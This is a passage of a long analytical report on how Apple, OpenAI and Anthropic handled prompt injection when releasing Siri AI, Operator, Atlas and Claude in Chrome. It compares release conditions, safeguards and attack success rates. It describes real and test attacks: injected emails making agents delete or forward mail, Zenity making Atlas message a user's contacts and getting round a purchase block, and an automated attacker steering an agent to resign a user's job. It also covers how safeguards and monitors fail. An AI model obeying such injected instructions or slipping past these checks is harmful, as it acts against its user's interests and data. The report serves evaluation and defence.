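Apple gave much the same explanation in public. Craig Federighi, its head of software, told the audience at WWDC in June 2025 that the work needed more time "to reach our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025). He told Ulanoff (2025), in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*, that Apple had expected to deliver the features by December 2024 or, failing that, by spring. He said Apple spent months improving its first design, found that it could not reach the necessary quality, and moved to a second design, which it extended across the whole of Siri.

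In the Wall Street Journal interview *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More*, Stern (2025) asked whether the 2024 demonstration had been real. Federighi answered that Apple had filmed working software, but that it became unreliable "off the beaten path", when people made requests nobody had planned for. Greg Joswiak, the head of marketing, said that releasing it would have meant "an error rate that we felt was unacceptable". He did not say what the rate was or what rate would have been acceptable.

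### Was security part of the reason?

The day after Apple's statement, Willison wrote that he had "a hunch that this delay might relate to security". He said the new Siri's access to private data, exposure to messages from strangers and ability to take actions made the worst possible combination for prompt injection. He had warned about this kind of personal assistant in November 2023 and thought the problem was no closer to being solved in 2025.

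The hunch was reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Neither Federighi nor Joswiak gave security as a reason, and Walker also talked about quality in the reported accounts of his meeting with his own staff, where he had less need to keep to a public message. Willison himself offered a simpler explanation when Walker's figures came out. He wrote that features failing a fifth to a third of the time were unacceptable in a consumer product, and guessed that the cause was the small models that run on a phone. Apple would have had to delay an assistant that unreliable even if no one were trying to attack it. Security could still have been a contributing cause that Apple preferred not to discuss.

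### What Apple released

Apple (2026) introduced the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that the public release was set for 14 September and that Apple had used Google's Gemini models in training the assistant. It launched as a beta, at first only in English.

Siri AI can find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, draft new emails, edit and share photos, and answer questions from the web. US users can also point the camera at a restaurant bill and split it with friends through Apple Cash. These abilities give the assistant all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", as Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* pointed out in June. At that time, no independent researchers had tested the assistant in ordinary use.

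Apple was open about the risk, at least with developers. In Apple's developer talk *Secure your app* (2026), an engineer calls solving prompt injection "an active research area", so the aim for now is to limit the harm. He distinguishes two kinds of damage. In data poisoning, the agent performs the right action with the wrong details, such as sending the attacker a message meant for the user's mother. In action poisoning, it performs a different action, such as opening a malicious web page when the user only asked for a summary.

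The main safeguard for actions in apps is a check outside the language model. Apple rates the risk of each type of action by its effects, so deleting photos counts as riskier than setting a timer. When Siri's model chooses an action, a separate component combines that rating with the current state of the device. If the total risk is high, the user must confirm the action before it runs. An injected instruction can trick the model into choosing the action but cannot bypass the confirmation, which ordinary software enforces. The protection still depends on accurate risk ratings and the user's attention, and an attack that the system rates as low-risk runs without confirmation.

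Apple also described markers that label outside text as untrusted, and the engineer conceded that a well-made injection could get around them. He said that Apple had used some of the safeguards in the talk when designing Siri AI, but did not say which. In Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), engineers described the same general approach of restricting what the model may do. This shows that Apple was designing against prompt injection by 2026, but it does not make the hunch about 2025 more likely, since any competent company building this assistant would have had to do the same.

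Early impressions were mixed. A tester for Gizmodo thought Siri AI was less likely than other chatbots to hallucinate when it drew on the user's own apps, but when he asked for photos of his family, it showed the right caption above an empty black space. After the release, *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026) described it as better than the old Siri but still inconsistent. *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) described trouble with lists and smart-home commands and explained how to switch back to the old version. Apple's announcement included no success rate to compare with Walker's two-thirds to 80%, so the improvement is hard to measure.

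Whether Apple met its revised date depends on what "in the coming year" meant. Taken literally, the period ended in March 2026, and Apple missed it. Gruber took the phrase to mean the software cycle that began in autumn 2025, which proved one cycle too early. Apple later confirmed that it meant 2026, and it met that date. Federighi had also said that Apple would not announce a release date until it had a version ready for people to try, and developers got Siri AI on the day Apple introduced it in June 2026.

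### Why the companies waited

| | Alexa+ | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| First shown | September 2023 | June 2024 |
| Target missed | October 2024 | December 2024, then spring 2025 |
| Reason given | Hallucination, speed, reliability | Quality, error rate |
| First public access | Preview from March 2025 | Beta from September 2026 |
| Wait since first shown | 18 months | 27 months |
| Error rate in launch announcement | None | None |

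Both delays happened mostly because the products were unfinished. Amazon's engineers were struggling to connect two kinds of software, and Apple abandoned a design after months of work on it. A company has little to gain from launching a product in that state, whatever it thinks about safety. Both companies also launched once the main functions worked, without announcing that hallucination or prompt injection had reached a particular level, which fits this explanation.

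Concern for the brand helps explain why these two companies waited while others shipped. Alexa was already in hundreds of millions of devices, and people like Thalberg judged the new version by whether it still turned the lights on, whereas a start-up's chatbot has no earlier version to be compared with. Gruber thought that Apple could survive bad publicity over a delay but must not lose its users' trust. Yet concern for the brand had also pushed Apple to announce the features early. Gruber argued that without the excitement over generative AI, on Wall Street and elsewhere, Apple would have announced them a year later. Instead it advertised them with the iPhone 16 before they were ready, and The Keyword (2026) reports that it settled a class action by buyers of that phone for $250 million.

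A company protecting its reputation will also worry most about failures that customers notice. A user will notice a wrong arrival time the same day but may never learn that an email made the assistant leak a document.

Caution is harder to establish because, from outside, it usually looks the same as ordinary quality control, which would also keep a company from shipping features that fail a third of the time. Both companies still deserve some credit for holding back, since by Walker's account rivals might have shipped. Stronger evidence of caution would be a company withholding an assistant that worked well and pleased its customers, only because an attacker could exploit it.

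Apple kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the European Union at launch. It argued that EU competition law would force it to give rival assistants the same deep access to personal data, creating risks that its own design kept in check. Apple may believe this, but it also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out, and it released the same assistant on iPhones elsewhere while prompt injection remained unsolved.

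## OpenAI's browsing agents, from Operator to Atlas

According to news reports in January 2025, OpenAI had delayed Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, because of worries about prompt injection. The company itself announced no delay, and it released Operator that same month. By late 2026, it had given its agents more tools, more users and access to people's own browsers, while still describing prompt injection as an open problem.

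### Plugins and the reported delay

OpenAI's warnings go back to March 2023, when it introduced plugins to connect ChatGPT to outside services, including a web browser. OpenAI said in the announcement that its testers had found ways to use plugins for prompt injection if it released them without safeguards. It offered plugins to a small group of users first.

The claim that prompt injection delayed Operator comes from The Information, as relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024). Bloomberg had already reported in November 2024, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's executives had told staff to expect a January launch. If prompt injection did delay Operator, OpenAI had probably settled on January by November, and the earlier date it missed was never public. The Information's report is some evidence that people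 inside OpenAI took the flaw seriously, but it does not show that the company had made the release depend on a fix.

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, criticised Anthropic at about the same time for releasing an agent without proper safeguards, and said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same. Anthropic's agent, released in October 2024, was a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Willison (2025) notes in *Introducing Operator* that people had to run it in a sealed-off software environment on their own hardware, and that it failed its first test against prompt injection. Zaremba had an interest in criticising a rival, but his remark also implied that OpenAI should have proper safeguards in place before releasing an agent, though he did not say how well they had to work.

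### Operator's release condition

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. *Introducing Operator* (2025) said the company would open the agent to Plus, Team and Enterprise customers and build it into ChatGPT "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale". This is the closest OpenAI's statements about its browsing agents come to a release condition. It doesn't mention prompt injection or set a failure rate, and it leaves OpenAI to decide whether the condition has been met.

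Operator had several layers of defence. It was supposed to ask for approval before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email, and to refuse some tasks, including bank transactions. The user had to watch it work on email and financial sites. A second model monitored the screen and could pause the task if it detected something suspicious. It also raised false alarms. Willison relays a case in which Operator stopped because the screen contained the words "I can assist with any user request", which the user had typed as a meme caption.

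OpenAI said the model had detected all but one of the injections in an early internal red-teaming session. But Operator's system card, which Willison quotes, called adversarial robustness "still an open research problem" and predicted that attackers would invent new injections. Willison expected the attackers to succeed. He advised people to start a fresh session for every task, so that the agent would not be logged in to accounts from earlier tasks.

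Less than four weeks later, Willison (2025) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which Operator visited a user's logged-in account on the forum Hacker News and leaked the private email address stored there. Operator stayed logged in between sessions by default.

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3. In an addendum to o3's system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that the new model was susceptible to 20% of the attacks in a systematic test of prompt injection, compared with 23% for the January model, which had recognised all but one attack in a red-teaming session. Both percentages seem to describe the models without the monitor, which OpenAI called the primary layer of defence and had left unchanged.

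### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which built Operator into ChatGPT. The agent could also write long research reports, run code and read from connected services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that prompt injection could do more harm than in earlier launches because the agent had access to more tools at once. OpenAI therefore switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, so that an attacker could not steal data from it, and restricted which files the code-running tool could download. The company said it might revisit both restrictions.

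The card compares the agent with both versions of Operator on attacks that red-teamers had found. The new agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages 95% of the time, up from 89% for the o3 version and 82% for the original. It resisted data theft less often than the o3 version did. The rates were 78% and 80% when the attack targeted data already in the conversation, and 67% and 75% when the agent had to fetch the data before leaking it.

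These results also leave out the other defences. The agent asked for confirmation in every test that involved completing a financial transaction, and in 99.9% of those that involved sending a high-stakes message. It refused 89% of the tasks that OpenAI didn't want it to do at all, such as transferring money between accounts, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator.

This launch carried out part of a plan that OpenAI had said in January would depend on its confidence. That condition is too vague to score, because whether OpenAI met it depends on which model the new agent is compared with. The agent resisted all three kinds of attack better than the January model had, but attackers could steal data through it more easily than through the model already in use. Confirmations and monitors also protected users, so OpenAI may have had good reason for its confidence, but it published no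 success rate for attacks against the complete system.

### Atlas and an "unsolved" problem

OpenAI launched a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025. Operator had worked in a separate browser on OpenAI's computers, but the agent in Atlas could work in the browser where a user was already logged in to email, shops and social media. Atlas also asked users to opt in to sharing their saved passwords.

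*Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a post on X about prompt injection by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. Stuckey listed OpenAI's precautions, including extensive red-teaming, training that rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions, and systems to detect and block attacks. Users could also run the agent logged out of their accounts. But he wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that attackers would spend significant time and resources trying to exploit it.

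Stuckey's statement is much stronger evidence of OpenAI's thinking than the reported delay, because he was responsible for security and wrote it himself. It is plainly a disclaimer. He did not promise a fix by any date, and OpenAI had not waited for one.

Attacks appeared within days. One user showed that a web page could get the agent to replace the clipboard's contents with a malicious link, which a victim might later paste into the address bar. Willison said the security and privacy risks still seemed "insurmountably high" to him, and that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully all the time. George Chalhoub, who studies human-computer interaction at University College London, thought many people would import their passwords and browsing history without understanding what they were sharing.

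### The December 2025 defence

Two months after the launch, OpenAI explained how it hoped to stay ahead of attackers. It had built an automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The model made many attempts to get the browser agent to do something harmful, such as sending an email or making a bank transaction, and received a reward for each success. The rewards made it more likely to repeat whatever had worked.

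The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and can repeat the process several times before committing to a final attack. The record is more useful than a pass or fail result because it shows where an attempt went wrong. OpenAI does not disclose the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over real ones.

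OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent against the best attacks, prioritizing those that work on the current version. It also uses the records to find weaknesses in the monitors and in the safety instructions given to the model. If outsiders start using a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through the same process. The agent must still ask the user to confirm consequential actions, such as completing a purchase, so the user has a chance to stop an attack that gets past the model.

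The automated attacker found injections that could steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In the one demonstration OpenAI published, the agent resigned from the user's job. OpenAI gave no success rate from before or after the retraining, so its post doesn't show how much safer the retrained agent was.

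Some security researchers doubted that this approach could fix the underlying problem. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic". He wanted much clearer limits on what an agent may do and whose instructions it should follow. Until then, he thought it reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users.

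Eriksen is right that training only covers the attacks someone has found and whatever resembles them, so its value depends on how thorough the search for attacks is. OpenAI tested GPT-Red, the automated attacker it described in 2026, on a set of indirect prompt injection scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target. It found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. This is a good argument for automating the search, but it also suggests that an agent could pass a human red-teaming exercise and still be an easy target for an attacker with a similar tool.

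### Measured rates in 2026

OpenAI reports results for what it calls direct and indirect prompt injection. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak. Indirect attacks are prompt injection in the usual sense, so their success rate is the one that matters for a browsing agent. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models had slightly lower indirect rates (3.32% and 2.94%).

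In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that resistance to indirect attacks had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%. The share of successful attacks therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

| Model | Reported | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, original | May 2025 | OpenAI's Operator test | 23% | OpenAI |
| Operator, o3 version | May 2025 | OpenAI's Operator test | 20% | OpenAI |
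| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Theft of data the agent must fetch | 33% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | GPT-Red, indirect | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | GPT-Red, indirect | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |

None of these tests covers the whole period from Operator to Astra, so the fall from 23% to 0.21% does not measure progress. OpenAI has also retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models score too well on them.

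The last two rows come from a benchmark of 1,810 attacks by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, covering coding, computer use and other tools. These rates cover 15 attempts, so they are naturally higher than GPT-Red's single-attempt averages, but they also show a smaller improvement. If attempts were independent, rates of 27.0% and 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% for a single attempt, an improvement by a factor of 3.5 instead of 18. This conversion is rough, but the gap is too wide to come from the number of attempts alone. A likely reason is that OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train and to test its models, and a model should do best against the kind of attacker it was trained against.

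GPT-6 Astra's gains also did not extend to every model OpenAI released. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes its figure from OpenAI's October update on Sol, a sister model to Astra. The score implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, which is about 14 times Astra's rate if OpenAI used the same test for both. Users who read that "GPT-6" resists prompt injection therefore need to know which GPT-6 model is running their agent.

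Robustness can also fall from one version to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the seven highlights of the model's system card, none of which is about prompt injection. One is a regression in jailbreak resistance, which OpenAI partly corrected by changing when the model refuses high-risk requests.

OpenAI's September card also has some evidence on confirmations. The company tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. Without instructions about when to ask the user, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. The instructions did not reduce Astra's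 rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them. An agent can leak data through an action that looks too ordinary to need approval.

Another experiment in the card comes closer to testing prompt injection. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment with a message board full of instructions to behave badly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of trials. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27% of trials but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. The drop to zero is still a large improvement in a situation that real agents could easily encounter.

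### What became of Atlas

The best outside evidence about Atlas itself comes from the security company Zenity. *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Zenity's researchers showed at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 that they had made the browser act against its user. The user had asked Atlas only to sign up for a newsletter, but it also sent messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In a similar attack, OpenAI's protections blocked a direct purchase on Amazon, but the researchers found another way to get the order placed.

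Michael Bargury of Zenity said that Atlas had more safeguards than any of the rival products his team tested, but that the team still got past them. Zenity had reported its findings to OpenAI in January, within weeks of the December announcement that a retrained agent had reached all Atlas users. The findings show that the automated attacker had left serious gaps, which is consistent with the announcement because it covered only attacks that OpenAI had discovered. OpenAI confirmed that it had since strengthened Atlas and extended the same measures to the browsing features in the ChatGPT app.

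Atlas was due to stop working two days after Antipov's article. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users to export their bookmarks before 9 August 2026 and move to the ChatGPT desktop app or its Chrome extension. It gave no sign that prompt injection was the reason for the closure. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the closure as a "reshuffle" more than a retreat from browsing, part of an effort to cut side projects and compete with Anthropic.

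The agent's abilities remained available after the browser was discontinued, and access kept growing. The desktop app can log in to accounts, download files and work in several tabs. In late September, OpenAI added a section to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", agents that are always on. Operator had stopped when its user looked away from a sensitive site, but that safeguard is hard to combine with an agent meant to work all day. In October, OpenAI announced in *Versioonimärkmed* (2026), the Estonian version of its release notes, that people on every ChatGPT plan could connect their iCloud mail and calendar. ChatGPT could now access email on any plan, whereas in January 2025 an agent could do so only under a $200 subscriber's supervision, though reading an inbox is less risky than acting in it.

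### A delay, then disclaimers

OpenAI did not promise in these statements to fix prompt injection before release. The Information reported a delay, but OpenAI had not announced the original date or a level of security that Operator had to reach. The January 2025 condition was about safety in general. After that, OpenAI called robustness an open research problem, warned in July that injections could do more harm than before, called prompt injection unsolved in October and said in December that it would probably never be fully solved. Anthropic, by contrast, had named vulnerabilities it wanted to fix before the general release of its Chrome extension.

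OpenAI therefore broke no promise on prompt injection when it widened access, and Rehberger's and Zenity's attacks confirmed its disclaimers. But an accurate warning does not make the release a good decision, and OpenAI still has to explain why it went ahead despite the risk.

OpenAI also made one forecast in the December post, saying it was optimistic that its methods could "continue to materially reduce real-world risk over time". Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test and, by a smaller margin, on Gray Swan's. If the forecast was about the model's resistance to attack, OpenAI has met it on its own measure. But real-world risk also depends on how much the agents can reach, which has grown, so a reduction in harm remains unproven.

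### Trusting an agent like a colleague

In the same post, OpenAI said it wanted people to trust the agent with their browser as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Stuckey had stated almost the same goal when Atlas launched in October, so this doesn't appear to be a retreat to a softer goal. But OpenAI's outlook had changed. Calling the problem "unsolved" in October left open the possibility of a full solution, which OpenAI considered unlikely by December.

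There is a good case that this was realistic. According to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned the same month that the attacks might never be fully mitigated. Companies let employees read email from strangers, knowing that some will fall for a scam, and limit the damage with spending caps and second signatures. If an agent were as hard to fool as a careful employee, it would be reasonable to use it with similar precautions. A promise of complete safety would have been less honest and might have encouraged people to drop those precautions.

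The case against the goal is that it is too weak for a product already on sale. It has no measurable target or deadline, so OpenAI can't miss it. By calling it a long-term goal, Stuckey also conceded that the agent had not reached it, yet OpenAI was offering the agent to the public. OpenAI could have made the goal a release condition and widened access only after the agent proved as trustworthy as a careful colleague.

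The comparison with a colleague also leaves out scale. If an agent comes across 20 injections in a year, and each has GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% chance of success on OpenAI's test, the chance that at least one works is about 54%. At GPT-6 Astra's 0.21%, it is about 4%. Most people would not call a colleague security-aware if he had a 54% chance each year of handing over the inbox, but 4% may be better than many careful people manage. Across a million users, though, even the lower rate would mean about 41,000 hijacked agents a year. Most real attacks are probably weaker than GPT-Red's, and OpenAI's other defences would stop some of them, so these numbers illustrate the effect of scale rather than estimate the actual risk.

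OpenAI never claimed that it would solve the problem, and was right not to, so the realists have the stronger argument about wording. The critics have the stronger one about the order of events, because OpenAI said in January 2025 that it would be confident in safety before widening access, and then gave more users access to an agent whose model was worse at resisting data theft than the one it replaced. OpenAI could make the colleague standard testable by sending the same scams to its agents and to security-trained employees, and publishing how often each group fell for them.

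## Claude in Chrome and the condition set for its release

When Anthropic let the first users try its browser agent in August 2025, it published how often attacks on the agent succeeded and said it wanted those rates to fall before giving more people access. This is the clearest release condition on record for prompt injection. Anthropic published new test results as it widened access over the following year, so readers can use its own figures to check whether it met the condition.

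### The condition of August 2025

The extension, first called Claude for Chrome and now Claude in Chrome, lets Claude read pages, click, type and fill in forms in the user's browser, with their existing logins. The pilot began on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month.

Anthropic set its condition in two sentences. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025) quotes one, which said that some vulnerabilities "remain to be fixed" before the extension could become generally available. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) quotes the other, which said that Anthropic wanted to consider a broader range of attacks and "learn how to get these percentages much closer to zero" before making the extension "more widely available". General availability normally means the end of testing, which could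 be a long way off, but "more widely available" could mean adding one user to the first 1,000. Anthropic did not list the vulnerabilities or say how close to zero would be close enough.

The percentages came from a test of 123 attacks in 29 scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded, and with safeguards, 11.2% did. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's email without asking. eWeek reports that new safeguards cut the success rate of browser-specific attacks, such as malicious instructions hidden in form fields, from 35.7% to zero.

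Both headline rates were for an autonomous mode that Anthropic did not recommend. By default, users chose which sites Claude could visit and had to confirm purchases and other risky actions. Anthropic also blocked whole categories of site, including financial services.

Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Two days earlier, he had predicted that no one could build this kind of browser extension safely. Although he thought Anthropic's approach was the most "open-eyed" he had seen, he expected it to fail. If attempts were independent, an attacker with an 11.2% chance of success each time would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts. Anthropic evidently agreed that the rate was too high for a general release, since it gave access to only 1,000 people. On most readings, a fall to 1% would have met Anthropic's condition, but it would not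 have satisfied Willison.

### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic widened access three weeks later. Its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* list an expansion to 10,000 Max users on 16 September and to everyone left on the Max waitlist on 29 September, and give no attack rates for either step. Claude also became able to keep working after the user switched tabs, handle several tabs at once, and navigate Gmail and Google Docs without detailed directions.

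Anthropic published new figures on 24 November, when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers and relabelled it a beta. It had built an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks that the model encountered, 10.7% succeeded against the original set-up, Claude Sonnet 4 with the August safeguards, and 1.4% succeeded against Opus 4.5 with new safeguards. Most of the improvement came from the safeguards, since the success rate was 2.0% for Sonnet 4 with the new safeguards and 7.6% for Opus 4.5 with the old ones.

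The 1.4% applied only to people who chose Opus 4.5. Users could instead choose Sonnet 4.5, at 1.9%, or the faster Haiku 4.5, at 2.4%, which had become the default in October. The same update let users approve a plan once and have Claude carry it out without asking again, so they had fewer chances to catch an attack that got through.

On 18 December Anthropic extended the beta to all paid plans. At some point during the beta, the Chrome Web Store listed more than 3 million users, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*, about 3,000 times as many as in the pilot.

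Claude in Chrome became generally available in late August 2026, a year after the pilot began, as GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported. The release covered every paid plan, as the beta had since December. The main change was how much Claude could do alone. Users could already turn on a mode called "Act without asking". Now a classifier could approve Claude's actions in place of the user, and this became the default in the extension's side panel for most plans. Anthropic had also relaxed the block on financial sites, which Claude can now visit with the user's permission.

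| Date | Who had access | Attack success rate reported | Attacks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max users | 23.6% without safeguards, 11.2% with | 123 test cases |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max users | None in release notes | |
| 29 September 2025 | Rest of the Max waitlist | None in release notes | |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max users, in beta | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model | Automated adaptive attacker |
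| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, in beta | None in release notes | |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, generally available | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model | Attacks by professional red-teamers |

The rates in the second-to-last column come from three different tests, so the fall from 11.2% to 0.3% does not measure progress on any one of them.

### How the defences work

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes three layers of defence. Its example of an attack is an injection that tells Claude, while it is drafting replies, to forward a user's emails to the attacker.

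The first layer is the model's training. Anthropic keeps a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models. In training, Anthropic rewards Claude for recognising injections in simulated web pages and refusing to follow them, even when they sound urgent or official. In the example, a well-trained model would draft the replies and ignore the hidden text.

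The probes are classifiers that scan the results of Claude's actions, such as the contents of an email it opens, for signs of an injection. If they find one, the email stays in place, but Claude gets a warning to treat it with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user before doing anything. Anthropic first used these probes with Opus 4.5 and has since trained them on more types of attack.

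The last layer, another classifier, checks each action, such as opening a new site or typing into a page, just before Claude performs it. It compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. Forwarding an inbox to a stranger has nothing to do with drafting replies, so the classifier should stop it even if the model and the probes both missed the hidden text.

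Anthropic says that the probes and the action classifier fail independently, because the probes examine what comes in and the classifier examines what goes out. If each missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. But some attacks are probably hard for both to catch. For example, hidden text might only change the bank details in a reply the user asked for. The probes may not distinguish that text from ordinary correspondence, and the action matches the request. An Apple engineer called this kind of attack data poisoning.

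### The original test and a harder one

By August 2026, the test Anthropic first developed for the pilot was too easy. No attack in it succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even with the probes and the action classifier switched off. Anthropic replaced it with a test that used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. It then tested Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards from November 2025, against the new attacks.

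| Set-up | Original test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, no safeguards | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 with November 2025 safeguards | 1.4% | 16.7% |
| Opus 5, no safeguards | 0% | 3.8% |
| Opus 5 with 2026 safeguards | Not reported | 0% |

The set-up let through 16.7% of attacks on the harder test, about twelve times the 1.4% it had let through in November 2025. Its safeguards had blocked more than 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on the original test, but blocked only about 5% on the harder one. The probes had apparently learned to recognise the techniques Anthropic knew about, and the red-teamers used others.

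Some of the gap has other causes. Anthropic ran the November test without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, and the later test with it. Thinking can make a model easier to attack. In Anthropic's June 2026 tests of Sonnet 4.6 with safeguards, 10.9% of attacks succeeded without thinking and 24.7% with it. A difference of that size could explain a doubling of the rate but not a twelvefold increase. Anthropic also replaced the model that judged which attacks had succeeded. The new grading produces fewer false alarms, so the change would, if anything, have lowered the later figures.

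The 1.4% rate was therefore accurate for Opus 4.5, but only against the attacks that Anthropic could generate at the time. Anyone deciding whether to connect Claude to an inbox needed to know how well it would resist attacks that Anthropic had not thought of. The November post itself gave a reason for doubt, because Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, yet its published rate came from an automated attacker. The 16.7% is not the true rate for 2025 either, because the red-teamers' attacks were much stronger than most attacks an ordinary user would meet. But a professionally skilled attacker could have achieved a similar rate against the extension while Anthropic was describing its risk as roughly 1%.

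The test also exposed weaknesses during the beta. In June 2026, Anthropic reported results for the safeguards then in its products, using 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. At least one attack succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 with thinking in 60 of the scenarios, and 24.7% of all attempts succeeded, the figure mentioned above. Against Opus 4.8, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. Users with the same safeguards could therefore face very different risks depending on the model they picked. An updated set of safeguards cut the rate to 1.16% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.08% for Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said it planned to introduce them across its products.

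Newer models were not always more robust. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview and 29.7% of the time against its successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic updated its safeguards in response, and no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded with them on. Attacks on the later Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 succeeded only 0.93% and 3.70% of the time without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that Opus 5 reached zero only with safeguards on. The headline was too generous, since Opus 4.5 had also looked nearly safe until Anthropic changed the attacks, and Anthropic itself calls prompt injection "a moving target".

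### What 0.3% means over time

At general availability, Fable 5 had the highest attack success rate of the newest models, at 0.3%. If Anthropic used the same 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, that is about four successes in 1,290 attempts. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in scenarios where little harm could result.

The models that scored 0% may not be much safer. If attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,290 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.23%. But attempts within one scenario are closely related, so it may be better to count scenarios. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

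Under the cumulative-risk formula, a 0.3% chance per attempt grows to 3% after 10 attempts, 26% after 100, 50% after 231 and 95% after 1,000. An attempt counts only if the injection is as strong as those in the test and Claude actually sees it, so a user would not reach these numbers by reading 1,000 web pages. Few people are likely to encounter 231 professional-quality attacks.

The formula exaggerates how quickly the risk grows, as it does for the other Claude models. VentureBeat reports that when an earlier model, Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight.

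The 0.3% rate may also understate the risk. It was measured against one set of attacks, and the history of the 1.4% rate suggests that a new set could succeed much more often. Across 3 million users, one email that worked on 0.3% of agents would hijack 9,000 of them, though such an email would tend to work on all agents or none.

### What outside researchers found

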